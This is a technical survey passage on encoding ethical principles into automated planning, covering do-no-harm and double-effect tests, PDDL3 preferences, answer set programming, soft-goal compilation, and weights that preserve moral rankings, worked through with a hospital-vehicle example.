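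The difficulty came from a train crash that the player could not prevent. A plan that ends with no bad facts passes the do-no-harm test immediately. In this puzzle, the crash was a bad fact in almost every state, so the program had to check that the player hadn't caused it. For a plan of 22 actions, that means going through 2²² = 4,194,304 shortened plans. The two versions that finished postponed this check until they had a plan that reached the goal. On the same puzzle without the crash, both took less than a second.

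Benninger also found that the rule for skipping actions can give wrong answers. In the original Sokoban files, each move specifies its starting and ending squares. If the program skips one move, the next no longer starts where the player is standing, so the program skips that too, along with much of the remaining plan. It may then miss a shortened plan that would have avoided the harm and approve a plan that caused it. Benninger solved this by rewriting the moves as directions, such as "right", but this increased the time for the planner's translation step from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds on a small puzzle.

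*Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022) summarises the 2020 journal version of Lindner and colleagues' work. The summary includes results for two kinds of deontology, one based on acts and one on goals, whereas the 2019 paper has only the first. A program can check either in time proportional to the size of the input. The utilitarian result is the same as in the 2019 paper. Stenseke and Balkenius contrast these results with a 2005 analysis in which both consequentialism and deontology can require exponential time, and conclude that how much computation ethical reasoning requires is still poorly understood.

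Checking a plan against deontology takes little computation here because the modeller has already decided which actions are bad. An agent could also work this out once and store the answer. Stenseke and Balkenius simulated an agent that repeatedly faced the same ten situations. When it turned each best action it found into a fixed rule, it did as well as an agent that compared all the consequences every time, and used about a twentieth of the computation. Stored rules save no computation in a situation the agent has never faced, which is when a planner is most useful.

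### Where the definitions go wrong

The harm tests check only the final state, so a plan that injures someone and later heals the injury passes do-no-harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a modeller who objects can add a fact, such as "someone has been injured", that stays true once it becomes true. Benninger suggests forbidding temporary harm in the definition itself. This would also speed up planning, because the planner could discard a state as soon as it contained avoidable harm.

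The do-no-harm test also fails when there is a backup cause, the problem that led Berreby and colleagues to reject but-for reasoning. If Billy's throw is an outside event, the bottle breaks even if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw passes the test. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe a sinking boat whose crew can save three people by throwing the biggest person overboard. That person would drown anyway, so if the case were written as a planning problem, throwing them overboard would pass the do-no-harm test.

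Lindner and colleagues show that do-no-instrumental-harm can forbid a plan that do-no-harm permits, although it is meant to be more tolerant because it allows harm as a side effect. In their example, a plan has a single action, which makes two facts p and h true, and h is bad. An outside event then achieves the goal if p and h are both true or both false, and makes h true in any case. Skipping the action would not avoid h, so the plan passes do-no-harm. But if the program deletes h from the action's effects, p is true and h is false when the event occurs, and the plan misses its goal. The harm is therefore a means to the goal, and the plan fails do-no-instrumental-harm.

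The example is artificial, but a medical robot could face the same conflict. Suppose it kills a patient who would have died that night anyway, to transplant an organ into someone else. Do-no-harm permits this because the patient would have died either way. Do-no-instrumental-harm forbids it because the transplant depends on the death. Most people would agree with do-no-instrumental-harm here, even though it is supposed to be the more tolerant principle.

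Whether a harm counts as a means depends on how the modeller divides the world into facts. HERA's version of double effect permits throwing the person off the boat, while the 2019 version forbids pushing the man off the footbridge. In the boat model, removing the person keeps the boat afloat, and the death is a separate fact that contributes nothing. In the footbridge model, the single fact `dead_on_track` covers both the death and the body that stops the trolley. If the modeller split it into "on the track" and "dead", the body would still stop the trolley after the program deleted the death, so do-no-instrumental-harm would permit the push. Double effect would still forbid it, but only because of the −1 assigned to pushing.

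The last condition of double effect, u(sₙ) > 0, also has a problem, because the sum includes facts that the plan does not affect. If pulling the lever diverted the trolley from one person to five, the final value would be 1 − 5 = −4, and the plan would fail. But if the modeller adds ten people who are safe at home, at +1 each, the total rises to 6, and double effect permits killing five people to save one. HERA avoids this by adding up only the direct consequences of the action. The utilitarian test is not affected, because the ten people add the same amount to every state.

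### Explaining a verdict to a user

A robot's users can object to its principle only if they understand it. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, built a system that explains the ethics of a plan and tested whether its explanations help users understand the principle. They use simpler planning tasks, without outside events, and only the deontological, utilitarian and do-no-harm principles. In their version of do-no-harm, a plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and one of the plan's actions had it as an effect. This test is quick, and under it, unlike under the 2019 version, Suzy would be responsible for the bottle. However, it detects a harm only if the modeller has listed that harm as an effect of an action.

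The system can also generate plans that follow a principle, by changing the planning task before the planner starts:

- For deontology, it removes all bad actions.
- For do-no-harm, it adds a record of whether the plan has produced each bad fact. At the end, each bad fact must either be false or not have come from the plan.
- For utilitarianism, it ranks all combinations of facts by value and asks the planner to reach them one after another, starting with the best. With 20 variables, there are more than a million combinations.

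The system explains why a plan is impermissible by looking for the facts that make it so. If a plan contains two bad actions, either one is enough to violate the deontological principle. The system can list both, so the user knows that removing just one would not make the plan permissible.

Users can also ask why the planner chose one plan rather than another. Suppose the planner follows do-no-harm and recommends leaving the lever alone, and the user asks why it did not recommend pulling it. The system then searches for a plan that includes pulling the lever and still satisfies do-no-harm. None exists, so it drops the principle, finds a plan that includes pulling the lever, and explains that this plan would cause one person's death. The user can then ask the same question under utilitarianism and learn that pulling the lever is permissible because it saves more lives.

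Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people for an online study and analysed the answers of 245, leaving out those who finished in under 3 minutes or took more than 30. Each participant read the lever version of the trolley problem and a robot's judgement of it, with an explanation based on one of the three principles. Three of the six groups read an explanation that covered only pulling the lever, and the other three read a contrastive one, which also covered doing nothing. The participants then read the footbridge version and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts: pushing is ethical, refraining is ethical, both are, or neither is.

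The predictions depended strongly on the principle behind the explanation. People who had read a utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than people who had read a deontological or do-no-harm one. The comparison between the utilitarian and deontological groups is more informative because both principles had permitted pulling the lever, so the groups would have made the same prediction if they had expected the robot to repeat its verdict. The deontological groups had read only that pulling a lever is "not inherently bad", so they must have worked out that pushing a man off a bridge is inherently bad.

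Contrastive explanations had no significant advantage over the shorter ones, although some differences came close to significance (p = 0.065 and p = 0.07). Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may supply the missing comparison themselves. Their study used only one pair of dilemmas, each with a single action to judge, so it does not show whether people could follow an explanation of a long plan. Krarup and colleagues expect that for a principle with several conditions, such as double effect, the robot may have to explain the principle as well as the verdict.

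## Why standard planning languages express ethical features badly

Krarup and colleagues had to rewrite the planning task before a standard planner could follow an ethical principle. Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2021), in *Generating preferred plans with ethical features*, write that current planning technology lacks "a simple and direct way to support ethical features". An ethical feature is a morally relevant property of a plan, such as dishonesty, that counts for or against it. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, make the same point and add that writing ethical rules by hand takes a lot of work because the rules depend so much on context.

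The complaint is mainly that ethical features are hard to express in standard planning languages. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* itself translates ethical rules into PDDL, so the language can express at least some of them. It expresses some ethical features better than others, and a few ethical tests do not fit it at all.

### What PDDL offers

A modeller who uses PDDL can set a goal for the final state and give each action a cost of zero or more. Fox and Long's *PDDL2.1* (2003) added numeric variables, such as the amount of fuel left, and the plan metric, a formula with which the modeller defines what makes one plan better than another. PDDL3 then added conditions on the whole course of a plan. Two of its operators suit ethical rules well:

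```
(sometime-before (operated) (consented))
(sometime-after  (broke-promise) (made-amends))
```

Under the first condition, a surgical robot may operate only if the patient has consented in some earlier state. A goal for the final state cannot express this, because the final state is the same whether the consent came before or after the operation. The second condition resembles Ross's duty to make amends.

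To make either condition soft, the modeller labels it as a preference and adds `is-violated`, multiplied by a weight, to the metric. Gerevini and Long kept the language simple, so modellers cannot nest these operators, and the conditions can refer only to states. Because the conditions cannot refer to actions, the hospital task needs the variable `lied`.

Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011), in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, designed a preference language without these two restrictions. It can express "never drive while it is snowing" in one line. In PDDL3, the modeller would have to make the driving action set an extra fact whenever it is snowing, and then forbid that fact. In practice, not every planner accepts the newer parts of PDDL. Planning.wiki, an online guide to the language, rates PDDL3 constraints as medium for planner support and low for usage.

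### The hospital scenario with moral values

In the hospital scenario, Jedwabny and colleagues give arrival a value of 10, taking the highway 5, the fine −6 and the lie −2. The three plans then have these totals:

| Plan | Arrival | Highway | Fine | Lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side road | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Highway, true identity | 10 | 5 | −6 | 0 | 9 |
| Highway, false identity | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2 | 13 |

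A planner that maximises the total therefore lies. PDDL3 can express these values without much trouble:

```
(:goal (and (at hospital)
            (preference speed   (took-highway))
            (preference no-fine (not (has-fine)))
            (preference honesty (not (lied)))))

(:metric minimize (+ (* 5 (is-violated speed))
                     (* 6 (is-violated no-fine))
                     (* 2 (is-violated honesty))))
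```

The metric counts penalties, so the benefit of the highway becomes a penalty of 5 for not taking it. The side road now has a total penalty of 5, the honest highway plan 6 and the lying plan 2, so their order is unchanged. The modeller could even do without preferences, because Keyder and Geffner prove that action costs can express anything soft goals can.

If the planner instead treats the ban on lying as a hard constraint, the side road wins by 10 to 9.

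A larger penalty for lying could also deter the lie, but the size needed depends on the value of the highway and the penalty for the fine. Let p be the penalty for the lie, h the value of the highway and f the penalty for the fine. The lying plan scores 10 + h − p, the honest highway plan 10 + h − f, and the side road 10. The lying plan is best exactly when p is smaller than both h and f. With h = 5 and f = 6, the penalty has to be above 5 to deter the lie (at exactly 5, the lying plan ties with the side road).

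If the modeller sets the penalty for lying at 5.5, the lying plan scores 9.5 and the vehicle takes the side road. If the passengers are in more of a hurry, so that the highway is worth 7, lying scores 11.5, the honest highway plan 11 and the side road 10, so the vehicle lies again. A penalty of 6 or more prevents this when only the highway's value changes, because paying the fine is then at least as good as lying. But it may not be enough if the fine rises too. With a penalty of 8, a highway worth 9 and a fine of 10, lying scores 11, the side road 10 and the honest highway plan 9. For any penalty, a large enough gain from speed combined with a large enough fine will make lying the best plan.

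### Prohibitions and priorities

A ban holds whatever the consequences, which can leave the vehicle with no plan. Suppose the side road is flooded and the toll machine rejects the vehicle's true identity, so only lying will get the passengers to hospital. If lying breaks a hard constraint, the planner finds no plan, but if lying carries a penalty, the planner lies however large the penalty, because arriving is a hard goal. The two encodings express different moral views, and no choice of weight makes them equivalent.

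Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, call a situation a moral conflict if no plan satisfies all of the agent's values. Detecting such a conflict can be as hard as planning itself. In PDDL3 the modeller can make some rules soft so that the planner still finds a plan, but has to decide in advance which ones the planner may break. That decision is easy for some norms. Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, treat interpersonal courtesy as a soft constraint, and few people would want a robot to abandon its task to avoid being rude.

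Between a ban and an ordinary penalty lies strict priority, under which the agent lies only if there is no honest way to reach the goal. A sufficiently large weight achieves this. In the hospital scenario, the other two penalties add up to 11, so a weight of 12 puts honesty first. But the bound is harder to find for costs that build up over the course of a plan, such as time or fuel. Gerevini and Long point out that the weight has to exceed any possible consumption, which may be impossible to determine. They suggest a different metric, in which C is the constraint that takes priority and t is the plan's total time:

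is-violated(C) + (1 − 1/t)

The part in brackets never reaches 1, so saving time can never make up for a violation. If the side road takes 40 minutes and the highway 20, the lying plan scores 1.95, the side road 0.975 and the honest highway plan 0.95. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest score, so the vehicle takes the highway under its own name (this metric ignores the fine). The formula works only if every plan takes at least one unit of time, because for shorter plans the part in brackets is negative and can outweigh the violation. A planner that can only add up fixed action costs cannot use the formula at all.

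### Context, duration and repetition

Whether an act is wrong can depend on the circumstances. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that could take an unauthorised shortcut. A passenger who urgently needs a doctor may justify it, while someone on a leisure trip probably does not. Gerevini and Long left conditional preferences to a later version of PDDL, but a modeller can get the same result by writing two preferences:

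```
(preference leisure (always (or (urgent) (not (on-shortcut)))))
(preference urgent-trip (always (or (not (urgent)) (not (on-shortcut)))))
```

If the first has a weight of 8 and the second a weight of 1, the shortcut has an action cost of 8 on a leisure trip and 1 on an urgent one. Another option is to use conditional effects. Grandi and colleagues describe a hospital robot whose air horn is annoying in most places but dangerous near the operating theatre, and they make the horn produce the fact `dangerous` only there. Keyder and Geffner show that action costs can also represent a penalty for a combination of two facts when neither is bad by itself.

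The number of cases can grow quickly. Three yes-or-no circumstances allow eight combinations, each of which might need its own weight. *Embedded ethics* gives the example of a highway where cars must normally drive at 80 km/h or more, but at 30 km/h or less on black ice. PDDL can easily express that exception, but if nobody has thought to include it, the planner will keep the car at 80 km/h or more on the ice.

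Timing causes a different problem. Suppose that a delivery robot parks in front of a fire exit, unloads for ten minutes and then drives away. In the final state the exit is clear, so a planner that scores only final states finds nothing wrong. The extra fact that Lindner and colleagues suggest for temporary harm would help here, but PDDL3 has a more direct solution:

```
(always (not (exit-blocked)))
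```

As a hard constraint, this keeps the exit clear throughout. As a preference, it adds the same penalty whether the robot blocks the exit for ten seconds or ten hours, so once the exit is blocked, the penalty is no lower if the robot clears it quickly. Gerevini and Long suggest that a later version could take into account how long a violation lasts. Until then, a modeller can add a numeric variable that increases for as long as the exit is blocked, and include it in the metric.

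Repeated wrongs create a similar loophole. Suppose the route to the hospital has two tolls and the vehicle lies at both. The first lie makes `lied` true. The second leaves it true and adds no penalty, so a vehicle that has lied once has no reason to be honest at the next toll. The modeller can prevent this by giving the action of presenting a false identity an action cost of 2, so that two lies add 4 to the plan's total cost. A soft precondition also works, because PDDL3 counts each time the agent performs the action without meeting it.

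PDDL3 also lets the modeller choose how to count violations when one act affects several people. Gerevini and Long give the example of tourists who should all visit Paris. If the modeller writes a single preference that every tourist visits Paris, the violation count is 1 no matter how many miss it. If each tourist has a separate preference, the count is the number who miss it. A modeller who wants to penalise deception must likewise decide whether a bus's false arrival announcement to a hundred passengers counts as one lie or a hundred. PDDL3 can represent either answer, but the choice may change which plan ranks best.

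### Values without a common scale

*Embedded ethics* expresses doubt that ethical considerations in real situations can be ordered on a single scale. A plan metric requires such a scale because it gives each plan a number, so any two plans must either tie or be ranked one above the other.

Suppose an elderly man does not answer when his care robot knocks on the bathroom door. The robot can go in to check whether he has fallen, or wait outside to respect his privacy. A modeller who can't say whether safety or privacy matters more might give both a weight of 5. The two plans then tie, which is different from being impossible to compare, because any small advantage breaks a tie. If waiting outside also saves a minute, and the model gives time any value, the robot waits. But someone who could not rank safety against privacy probably wouldn't let one minute decide between them.

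Grandi and colleagues define a comparison that does not rank the plans in such cases. One plan is better than another if it satisfies all the values the other satisfies and at least one more. Entering satisfies safety but not privacy, and waiting does the opposite, so neither plan is better. However, this comparison often leaves plans unranked when a ranking is needed. As they point out, it also does not rank a plan that breaks only "do not kill humans" against one that breaks only "do not leave the door open".

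Replacing the numbers with words doesn't solve the problem. Bienvenu and colleagues let users grade outcomes as best, good, indifferent, bad or worst. Users then don't have to invent exact weights, but the grades still form a single scale. To respect values that have no common scale, a system would have to find all the plans that no other plan beats and let a person choose among them. A single PDDL metric cannot express this requirement, although a modeller could find some of these plans by running the planner several times with different weights.

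### Omissions and outside events

Classical planning leaves out any change that the agent does not cause, so a modeller can easily overlook harm that the agent allows. Suppose a care robot taking tea to one resident passes another who has fallen. Driving past is not a separate action that the modeller could penalise, and the plan does not make any fact worse, since the second resident was already on the floor.

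PDDL3 can state a duty to help, with a deadline:

```
(forall (?r - resident)
   (always-within 5 (fallen ?r) (helped ?r)))
```

The modeller could also give `fallen` a negative value, so that the final state is better if the robot has helped. Neither solution represents what will happen to the resident if nobody comes, because that requires outside events in the task. Since version 2.2, PDDL has had a limited form of outside event, where a fact becomes true or false at a fixed time. This can model a shop that closes at six, but not the trolley problem, which requires the conditional events of Lindner and colleagues.

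In ordinary PDDL, a modeller can imitate such an event with a dummy action that the planner must insert after each of the agent's actions. The dummy action moves the trolley and kills whoever is on the track. The plan then contains steps that the agent does not perform, and any program that executes or explains the plan has to leave them out. The modeller must also make sure that the planner cannot avoid a death by ending the plan before the trolley arrives.

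### Tests that compare plans

A careful modeller can overcome most of these difficulties with extra variables, conditions and weights, though the result may be long and easy to get wrong. The exception is values that have no common scale. Some ethical tests raise a different kind of difficulty, because they depend on what the agent could have done instead.

A ban on lying can be checked by looking at one plan, but the utilitarian test also requires comparing that plan with its alternatives. In the hospital task, the side road scores 10 and fails the test because the vehicle could have reached a state worth 13. Without the action of presenting identity B, the best alternative is worth 9, so the side road passes. The vehicle drives the same route through the same states in both tasks, so a condition on the course of a plan must give the same answer both times. The utilitarian test gives different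 answers, so no such condition can express it for planning tasks in general.

The plan metric compares plans, so a planner can use it to search for the highest total. But the metric only sets what to optimise, and the modeller can't use it as one condition among others, for instance to ask for the quickest plan that passes the utilitarian test. Finding that plan takes two runs. The first finds the highest total the agent can reach, whether or not it achieves its goal, and the second searches for the quickest plan with that total as a hard constraint.

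The do-no-harm test compares a plan with shortened versions of itself. Suppose a robot opens a garden gate so that the postman can deliver a parcel, and the dog runs away. In one version of the task, the dog escapes only if the gate is open, while in the other it was about to jump over the fence anyway. In both versions of the task, the gate opens, the dog disappears and the parcel arrives, but the robot has caused harm only in the first.

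The test for harmful means has the same problem. In the version where the dog needs an open gate, the dog's escape is a means to the robot's goal if the postman is afraid of dogs and comes in only because this one has gone. If the postman would have come in anyway, the escape is a side effect. The course of events is the same in both cases, and the difference is in what would have happened if the dog had stayed.

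A modeller can bring some of these comparisons into the task, for example by adding a second copy of every variable, which outside events change but the robot's actions do not. This copy records what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, and a condition on the final state can forbid any harm that appears only in the original variables. However, the do-no-harm test of Lindner and colleagues requires checking every way of leaving out one or more of the plan's actions. Each way needs its own copy, so a plan with ten actions would need 1,023 copies.

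The simpler do-no-harm test of Krarup and colleagues needs no copies because it doesn't consider what would have happened otherwise. But if the modeller lists the dog's escape among the effects of opening the gate, the robot fails the test even when the dog would have jumped over the fence anyway.

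## Compiling ethical rules into soft goals and action costs, 2020 to 2022

Jedwabny and colleagues developed their remedy in two stages. In 2020, they left the planning task unchanged and added a set of norms and a utility function, which assigns a number to each value a variable can take. A norm is a prohibition or an obligation together with the facts it concerns. In the hospital task, ⟨prohibition, {lied = true}⟩ forbids the vehicle from lying, and ⟨obligation, {took_highway = true}⟩ would require it to take the highway. In 2021, they introduced ethical rules, which can express both utilities and norms, and showed how to translate them into PDDL.

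### Utilities and norms as a logic program

The 2020 version uses answer set programming. The programmer writes logical rules, and a solver program searches for sets of statements that satisfy all of them. If the statements include which action occurs at each step, each set describes a plan. An existing translator converts PDDL tasks into this form. The solver searches for plans with a fixed number of steps, so someone has to choose that number.

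Three rules do most of the ethical work. In shortened form, they are:

```
1 { occurs(A,t) : action(A) } 1.

forbidden(A,t,utility) :- possible(A,t), possible(B,t),
                          value(A,U), value(B,V), U < V.

:- occurs(A,t), forbidden(A,t,E), enforce(E).
```

The first rule makes exactly one action occur at step t. The symbol `:-` means "if", so the second rule forbids an action if another possible action has effects of higher total value. The third rule has nothing before the `:-`, so its conditions must never all hold together. It eliminates every plan in which the vehicle performs an action that an enforced ethical theory forbids.

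A norm can block an action in the same way, once a further rule marks the action as forbidden. For the ban on lying, this would do:

```
forbidden(A,t,norms) :- possible(A,t), effect(A,lied,true).
```

Presenting identity B sets `lied` to true, which rules out every plan that includes that action. An obligation, such as the duty to take the highway, is harder to enforce this way. No single action violates it, so the program has to check at the end whether the vehicle took the highway.

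Enforcing the utility rule and the ban together rules out every plan through the toll, including the honest highway plan, which breaks no norm. At the toll, presenting the true identity is worth −6 because of the fine, and presenting the false one is worth −2, so the utility rule forbids the true identity while the norm forbids the false one. If the side road is also closed, the vehicle has no plan at all. The utility rule forbids the honest action only because the program compares it with a lie that the vehicle may not tell. A modeller could fix this by comparing only actions that the norms allow, but the two theories would then no longer be independent, because the modeller would have given the norms priority.

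Jedwabny and colleagues chose answer set programming mainly because existing methods can explain its results. They suspected that most ethical planning is, in technical terms, ordinary planning with preferences, and that the need for explanations sets it apart. A solver can trace a statement such as `forbidden(present_id(a))` back to the rules and facts that produced it. In the case above, the trace would lead directly to the comparison with the lie.

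### Ethical rules, features and ranks

*Generating preferred plans with ethical features* introduced ethical rules, which define when a plan acquires an ethical feature. The modeller then specifies which features matter more than others. Jedwabny (2022) developed the approach further in *A preference-based approach to machine ethics for automated planning* and defined PDDL-Ethical, which extends PDDL with constructs of this kind. A later tool by Zhong and colleagues uses PDDL-Ethical and has a language model draft the rules. Each feature in the tool is positive or negative, and the user gives it a significance level from 1 to 5.

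In a simple notation for this approach, each rule has three parts: a trigger, which is either an action or the end of the plan; a condition that must hold at that moment; and the feature that the plan then acquires. Each feature has a rank, with higher numbers for more serious matters. A plan commits a violation if it acquires a negative feature or lacks a positive one. If the ranks are strict priorities, the planner compares two plans as an Ethan agent does, from the highest rank down.

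A consequentialist theory evaluates the final state, so its rules apply at the end of the plan. For the hospital task, the modeller could write one rule for the fine (rank 3), one for missing the benefit of the highway (rank 2) and one for the deception (rank 1), following the order of the utilities 6, 5 and 2. The side road plan then violates the rank 2 rule, the honest highway plan violates the rank 3 rule and the lying plan violates the rank 1 rule, so the vehicle lies. Adding up the utilities leads to the same choice here, but the two methods can give different results. A plan that both missed the highway and deceived someone would lose 7 units of utility, which is worse than a fine of 6, yet it would rank as better because neither violation has rank 3. To reproduce a utilitarian sum, the modeller has to use the utilities as weights.

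A deontological theory attaches the feature to the act:

when the vehicle performs `present_toll_id(B)`, the plan acquires *dishonesty*.

With no other rules, the two honest plans tie and the lying plan comes last. The consequentialist rule about deception also penalizes the lying plan in this task, but the two rules can give different results. If a passenger held up the false identity, `lied` might be true at the end although the vehicle had not performed the action. Only the consequentialist rule, which applies to the final state, would then penalize the plan.

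A mixed theory combines both kinds of rule in one ranking. The one below also distinguishes a leisure trip from an emergency:

| Trigger | Condition | Feature | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of plan | Urgent, highway not taken | Endangering the patient | 4 |
| `present_toll_id(B)` | None | Dishonesty | 3 |
| End of plan | Vehicle has a fine | Fine | 2 |
| End of plan | Not urgent, highway not taken | Delay | 1 |

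On a leisure trip, the side road causes only a delay, so the vehicle takes it. In an emergency, the side road endangers the patient, which is the most serious violation in the table, so the vehicle takes the highway. There it presents its true identity and pays the fine, because a fine ranks as less serious than dishonesty. The ranking is the same on both trips, and only the value of `urgent` differs.

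The third column of the table can name any properties that the modeller can rank. These need not be moral terms that philosophers would recognise, and the planner treats "dishonesty" like any other label.

### From rules to soft goals

A program translates the rules by first recording each feature as a fact. For example, the action of presenting identity B can be given the additional effect `dishonest = true`. Conditions on the final state are already facts or combinations of facts. Avoiding a negative feature or acquiring a positive one then becomes a soft goal, with a weight that depends on the rank.

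This translation turns the 2020 prohibition into a penalty, so the planner will still choose a plan that includes lying if there is no other way to reach the hospital. A modeller who wants an absolute ban can remove the action or add a hard constraint.

Some planners cannot handle soft goals, but many accept action costs. Keyder and Geffner had already found a way to turn one into the other in 2007, and Keyder and Geffner published it in a journal in 2009. Their method adds a kind of settling of accounts after the original plan:

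1. The planner inserts an action called `end`, which costs nothing and switches the task from normal mode to end mode. The original actions require normal mode, so none of them can follow.
2. For each soft goal p, the task has a new ordinary goal p′, meaning that the account for p is settled.
3. The planner can settle it with `collect(p)`, which costs nothing but requires p to be true, or with `forgo(p)`, which requires p to be false and costs as much as p is worth.

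Each account starts as unsettled, and both actions require it to be unsettled, so the planner can use exactly one of them for each soft goal. For honesty, with a weight of 4, the two actions could look like this in PDDL:

```
(:action collect-honesty
  :precondition (and (end-mode) (not (dishonest))
                     (not (honesty-settled)))
  :effect (honesty-settled))

(:action forgo-honesty
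  :precondition (and (end-mode) (dishonest)
                     (not (honesty-settled)))
  :effect (and (honesty-settled)
               (increase (total-cost) 4)))
```

Suppose the original plan is π and the compiled plan, with the extra actions at the end, is π′. The cost of π′ is the cost of the original actions plus the worth of every soft goal that π missed:

c(π′) = c(π) + Σ u(p), summed over the soft goals that π misses.

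The missed soft goals are all the soft goals minus those that π achieves. Since u(π) is the worth of the achieved ones minus c(π), the same cost is

c(π′) = −u(π) + Σ u(p), summed over all soft goals.

The last sum is the same for every plan, so the plan with the highest utility before the translation has the lowest cost after it. The planner can use an existing search method and treat the ethical costs like any others.

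In the emergency, with weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for ranks 1 to 4, the best compiled plan is:

```
go(house, toll), present_toll_id(A), go(toll, highway),
go(highway, hospital), end,
collect(no-danger), collect(honesty),
forgo(no-fine), collect(no-delay)
```

If driving has zero cost, the total is 2, compared with 4 for the lying plan and 8 for the side road. The `forgo` action also records for the user the one thing that counts against the plan. It does not explain why no better plan exists. The methods for answer set programming, or the contrasting plans of Krarup and colleagues, would be more useful for that.

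The four settling actions could come in any of 24 orders, all at the same cost, and ten soft goals would allow more than 3.6 million. To keep the planner from exploring these orders, Keyder and Geffner fix one by making each settled soft goal a precondition for settling the next.

Their method also covers penalties for combinations of facts. Suppose a modeller wants to penalise a vehicle for benefiting from a lie, meaning that it both lied and took the highway. The program instead rewards the vehicle if it did not lie or did not take the highway. It adds a new fact for this reward and two zero-cost actions that achieve the fact, one for each alternative. A vehicle that both lied and took the highway can use neither action, so it does not get the reward.

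### Testing the translation on planners

Keyder and Geffner tested their translation on tasks from international planning competitions, allowing each planner 30 minutes per task. Among planners that guarantee a lowest-cost plan, the best one designed for soft goals solved 71 of 180 tasks, while an ordinary planner solved 78 of the translated versions. The difference was greater among planners without this guarantee. The ordinary planner LAMA found the best plan or tied for it on 97 of 110 tasks, while the strongest of three planners designed for soft goals did so on 34.

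Another group had reached the opposite result with an earlier version of the translation. Keyder and Geffner attribute this partly to the lack of a fixed order and partly to a poor method of estimating costs, which led the planner to forgo every soft goal. If the soft goals were ethical rules, such a planner would find a plan that reaches the hospital, but it would not try to satisfy the goal of honesty. The translation guarantees that the lowest-cost plan is the one ranked best under the rules, but a planner that stops early may return a plan with a higher cost. Under strict priorities, that plan could contain a grave violation that was easy to avoid.

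The competition tasks involved activities such as operating lifts, making deliveries and woodworking, and none had weights chosen to enforce a moral ranking. They show that the translation is practical for ordinary soft goals. Ranked ethical rules can make the weights more extreme, since the highest may be thousands of times the lowest.

### Weights that preserve a ranking

A planner adds up costs, so a ranking survives the translation only if one violation at any rank costs more than all possible violations below it combined. Let b₁ be the greatest number of violations a plan can have at the lowest rank, b₂ the greatest number at the next rank, and so on. The smallest suitable whole-number weights are

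w₁ = 1,
wₖ = 1 + b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + … + bₖ₋₁wₖ₋₁.

Suppose a plan can have at most three violations of rank 1, two of rank 2 and one of rank 3. Rank 1 has weight 1. All three violations of rank 1 together cost 3, so rank 2 has weight 4. All the violations of ranks 1 and 2 together cost 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 11, so rank 3 has weight 12.

These weights always order plans correctly. If k is the highest rank at which two plans have different numbers of violations, the plan with more violations at that rank incurs at least wₖ more cost there. Violations at lower ranks can add at most wₖ − 1 more to the other plan's cost than to the first's, so the other plan still has the lower total cost.

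The weights can also be found by multiplication, because each one is the previous weight times one more than the previous bound:

wₖ = (1 + b₁)(1 + b₂) … (1 + bₖ₋₁).

In the example, w₃ = (1 + 3)(1 + 2) = 12. The weights work like place values in a number. If each rank can have at most nine violations, the weights are 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each digit of the total cost is the number of violations at one rank. A total of 205 means two violations of rank 3, none of rank 2 and five of rank 1. In the hospital encoding, each feature can count only once, so the weights double from rank to rank, giving the 1, 2, 4 and 8 used above.

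Without a bound on the number of violations, no finite set of weights can guarantee that the planner avoids the graver violation, because enough minor violations will always outweigh it. Suppose the modeller uses weights of 1, 4 and 12. A plan with five violations of rank 1 costs 5, while a plan with a single violation of rank 2 costs 4, so the planner chooses the plan with the graver violation.

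With soft goals, the number of violations at a rank can't exceed the number of soft goals at that rank, because the planner counts each soft goal only once. But this means that a second lie adds no penalty, as in the example with two tolls. If the modeller puts the cost on the action instead, the number of possible violations depends on the length of the plan.

There is always some limit, because a planner never needs to visit the same state twice when costs are zero or more, but this limit is seldom useful. A task with 20 true-or-false variables has 1,048,576 possible states, so its best plan might have up to 1,048,575 actions. If each action could be a violation at any rank, the weight of rank 5 would be 1,048,576⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is too large for a standard 64-bit integer. Even ten possible violations at each rank give rank 5 a weight of 14,641. A modeller who knows the task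 can usually set a much lower limit, for instance by counting the tolls on the route, but has to revise it when the task changes.

Ordinary costs need the same treatment. Suppose driving costs one unit per minute, and the side road takes 40 minutes while the highway takes 20. On the leisure trip, the side road costs 40 + 1 = 41 and the honest highway plan costs 20 + 2 = 22. The vehicle therefore takes the highway and incurs a fine to save time, which violates the ranking. If no plan takes more than 40 minutes, multiplying the ethical weights by 41 restores the order. The side road then costs 40 + 41 = 81 and the highway costs 20 + 82 = 102.

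Violations that come in degrees are harder to handle, because the argument above relies on two plans differing by at least one whole violation. If a rule limits how far a car may stray into the next lane, one plan might be better than another by a hundredth of a millimetre, and no fixed weight would make every such difference outweigh everything ranked below it. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) proposes a single cost function for ranked driving rules, whose solutions match the ranking in the limit. A modeller using action costs would have to round the violations into steps, such as one per ten centimetres. Rounding may be morally better anyway, since few people would want a car to accept a long list of lesser violations to avoid straying another hundredth of a millimetre.

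The planner can instead be run once for each rank. The first run finds the smallest possible number of violations at the highest rank. The next keeps that number as a hard constraint and minimises violations one rank down, and so on. This needs no weights, but it takes several runs, and the task has to count violations so that the constraint can refer to them.

### What the rules do not supply

Ethical rules handle context well because each has a condition, and they handle priority well if the modeller can set the bounds. However, the planner can check conditions only against facts in the planning task, and the task leaves out some of the distinctions that moral theories rely on.

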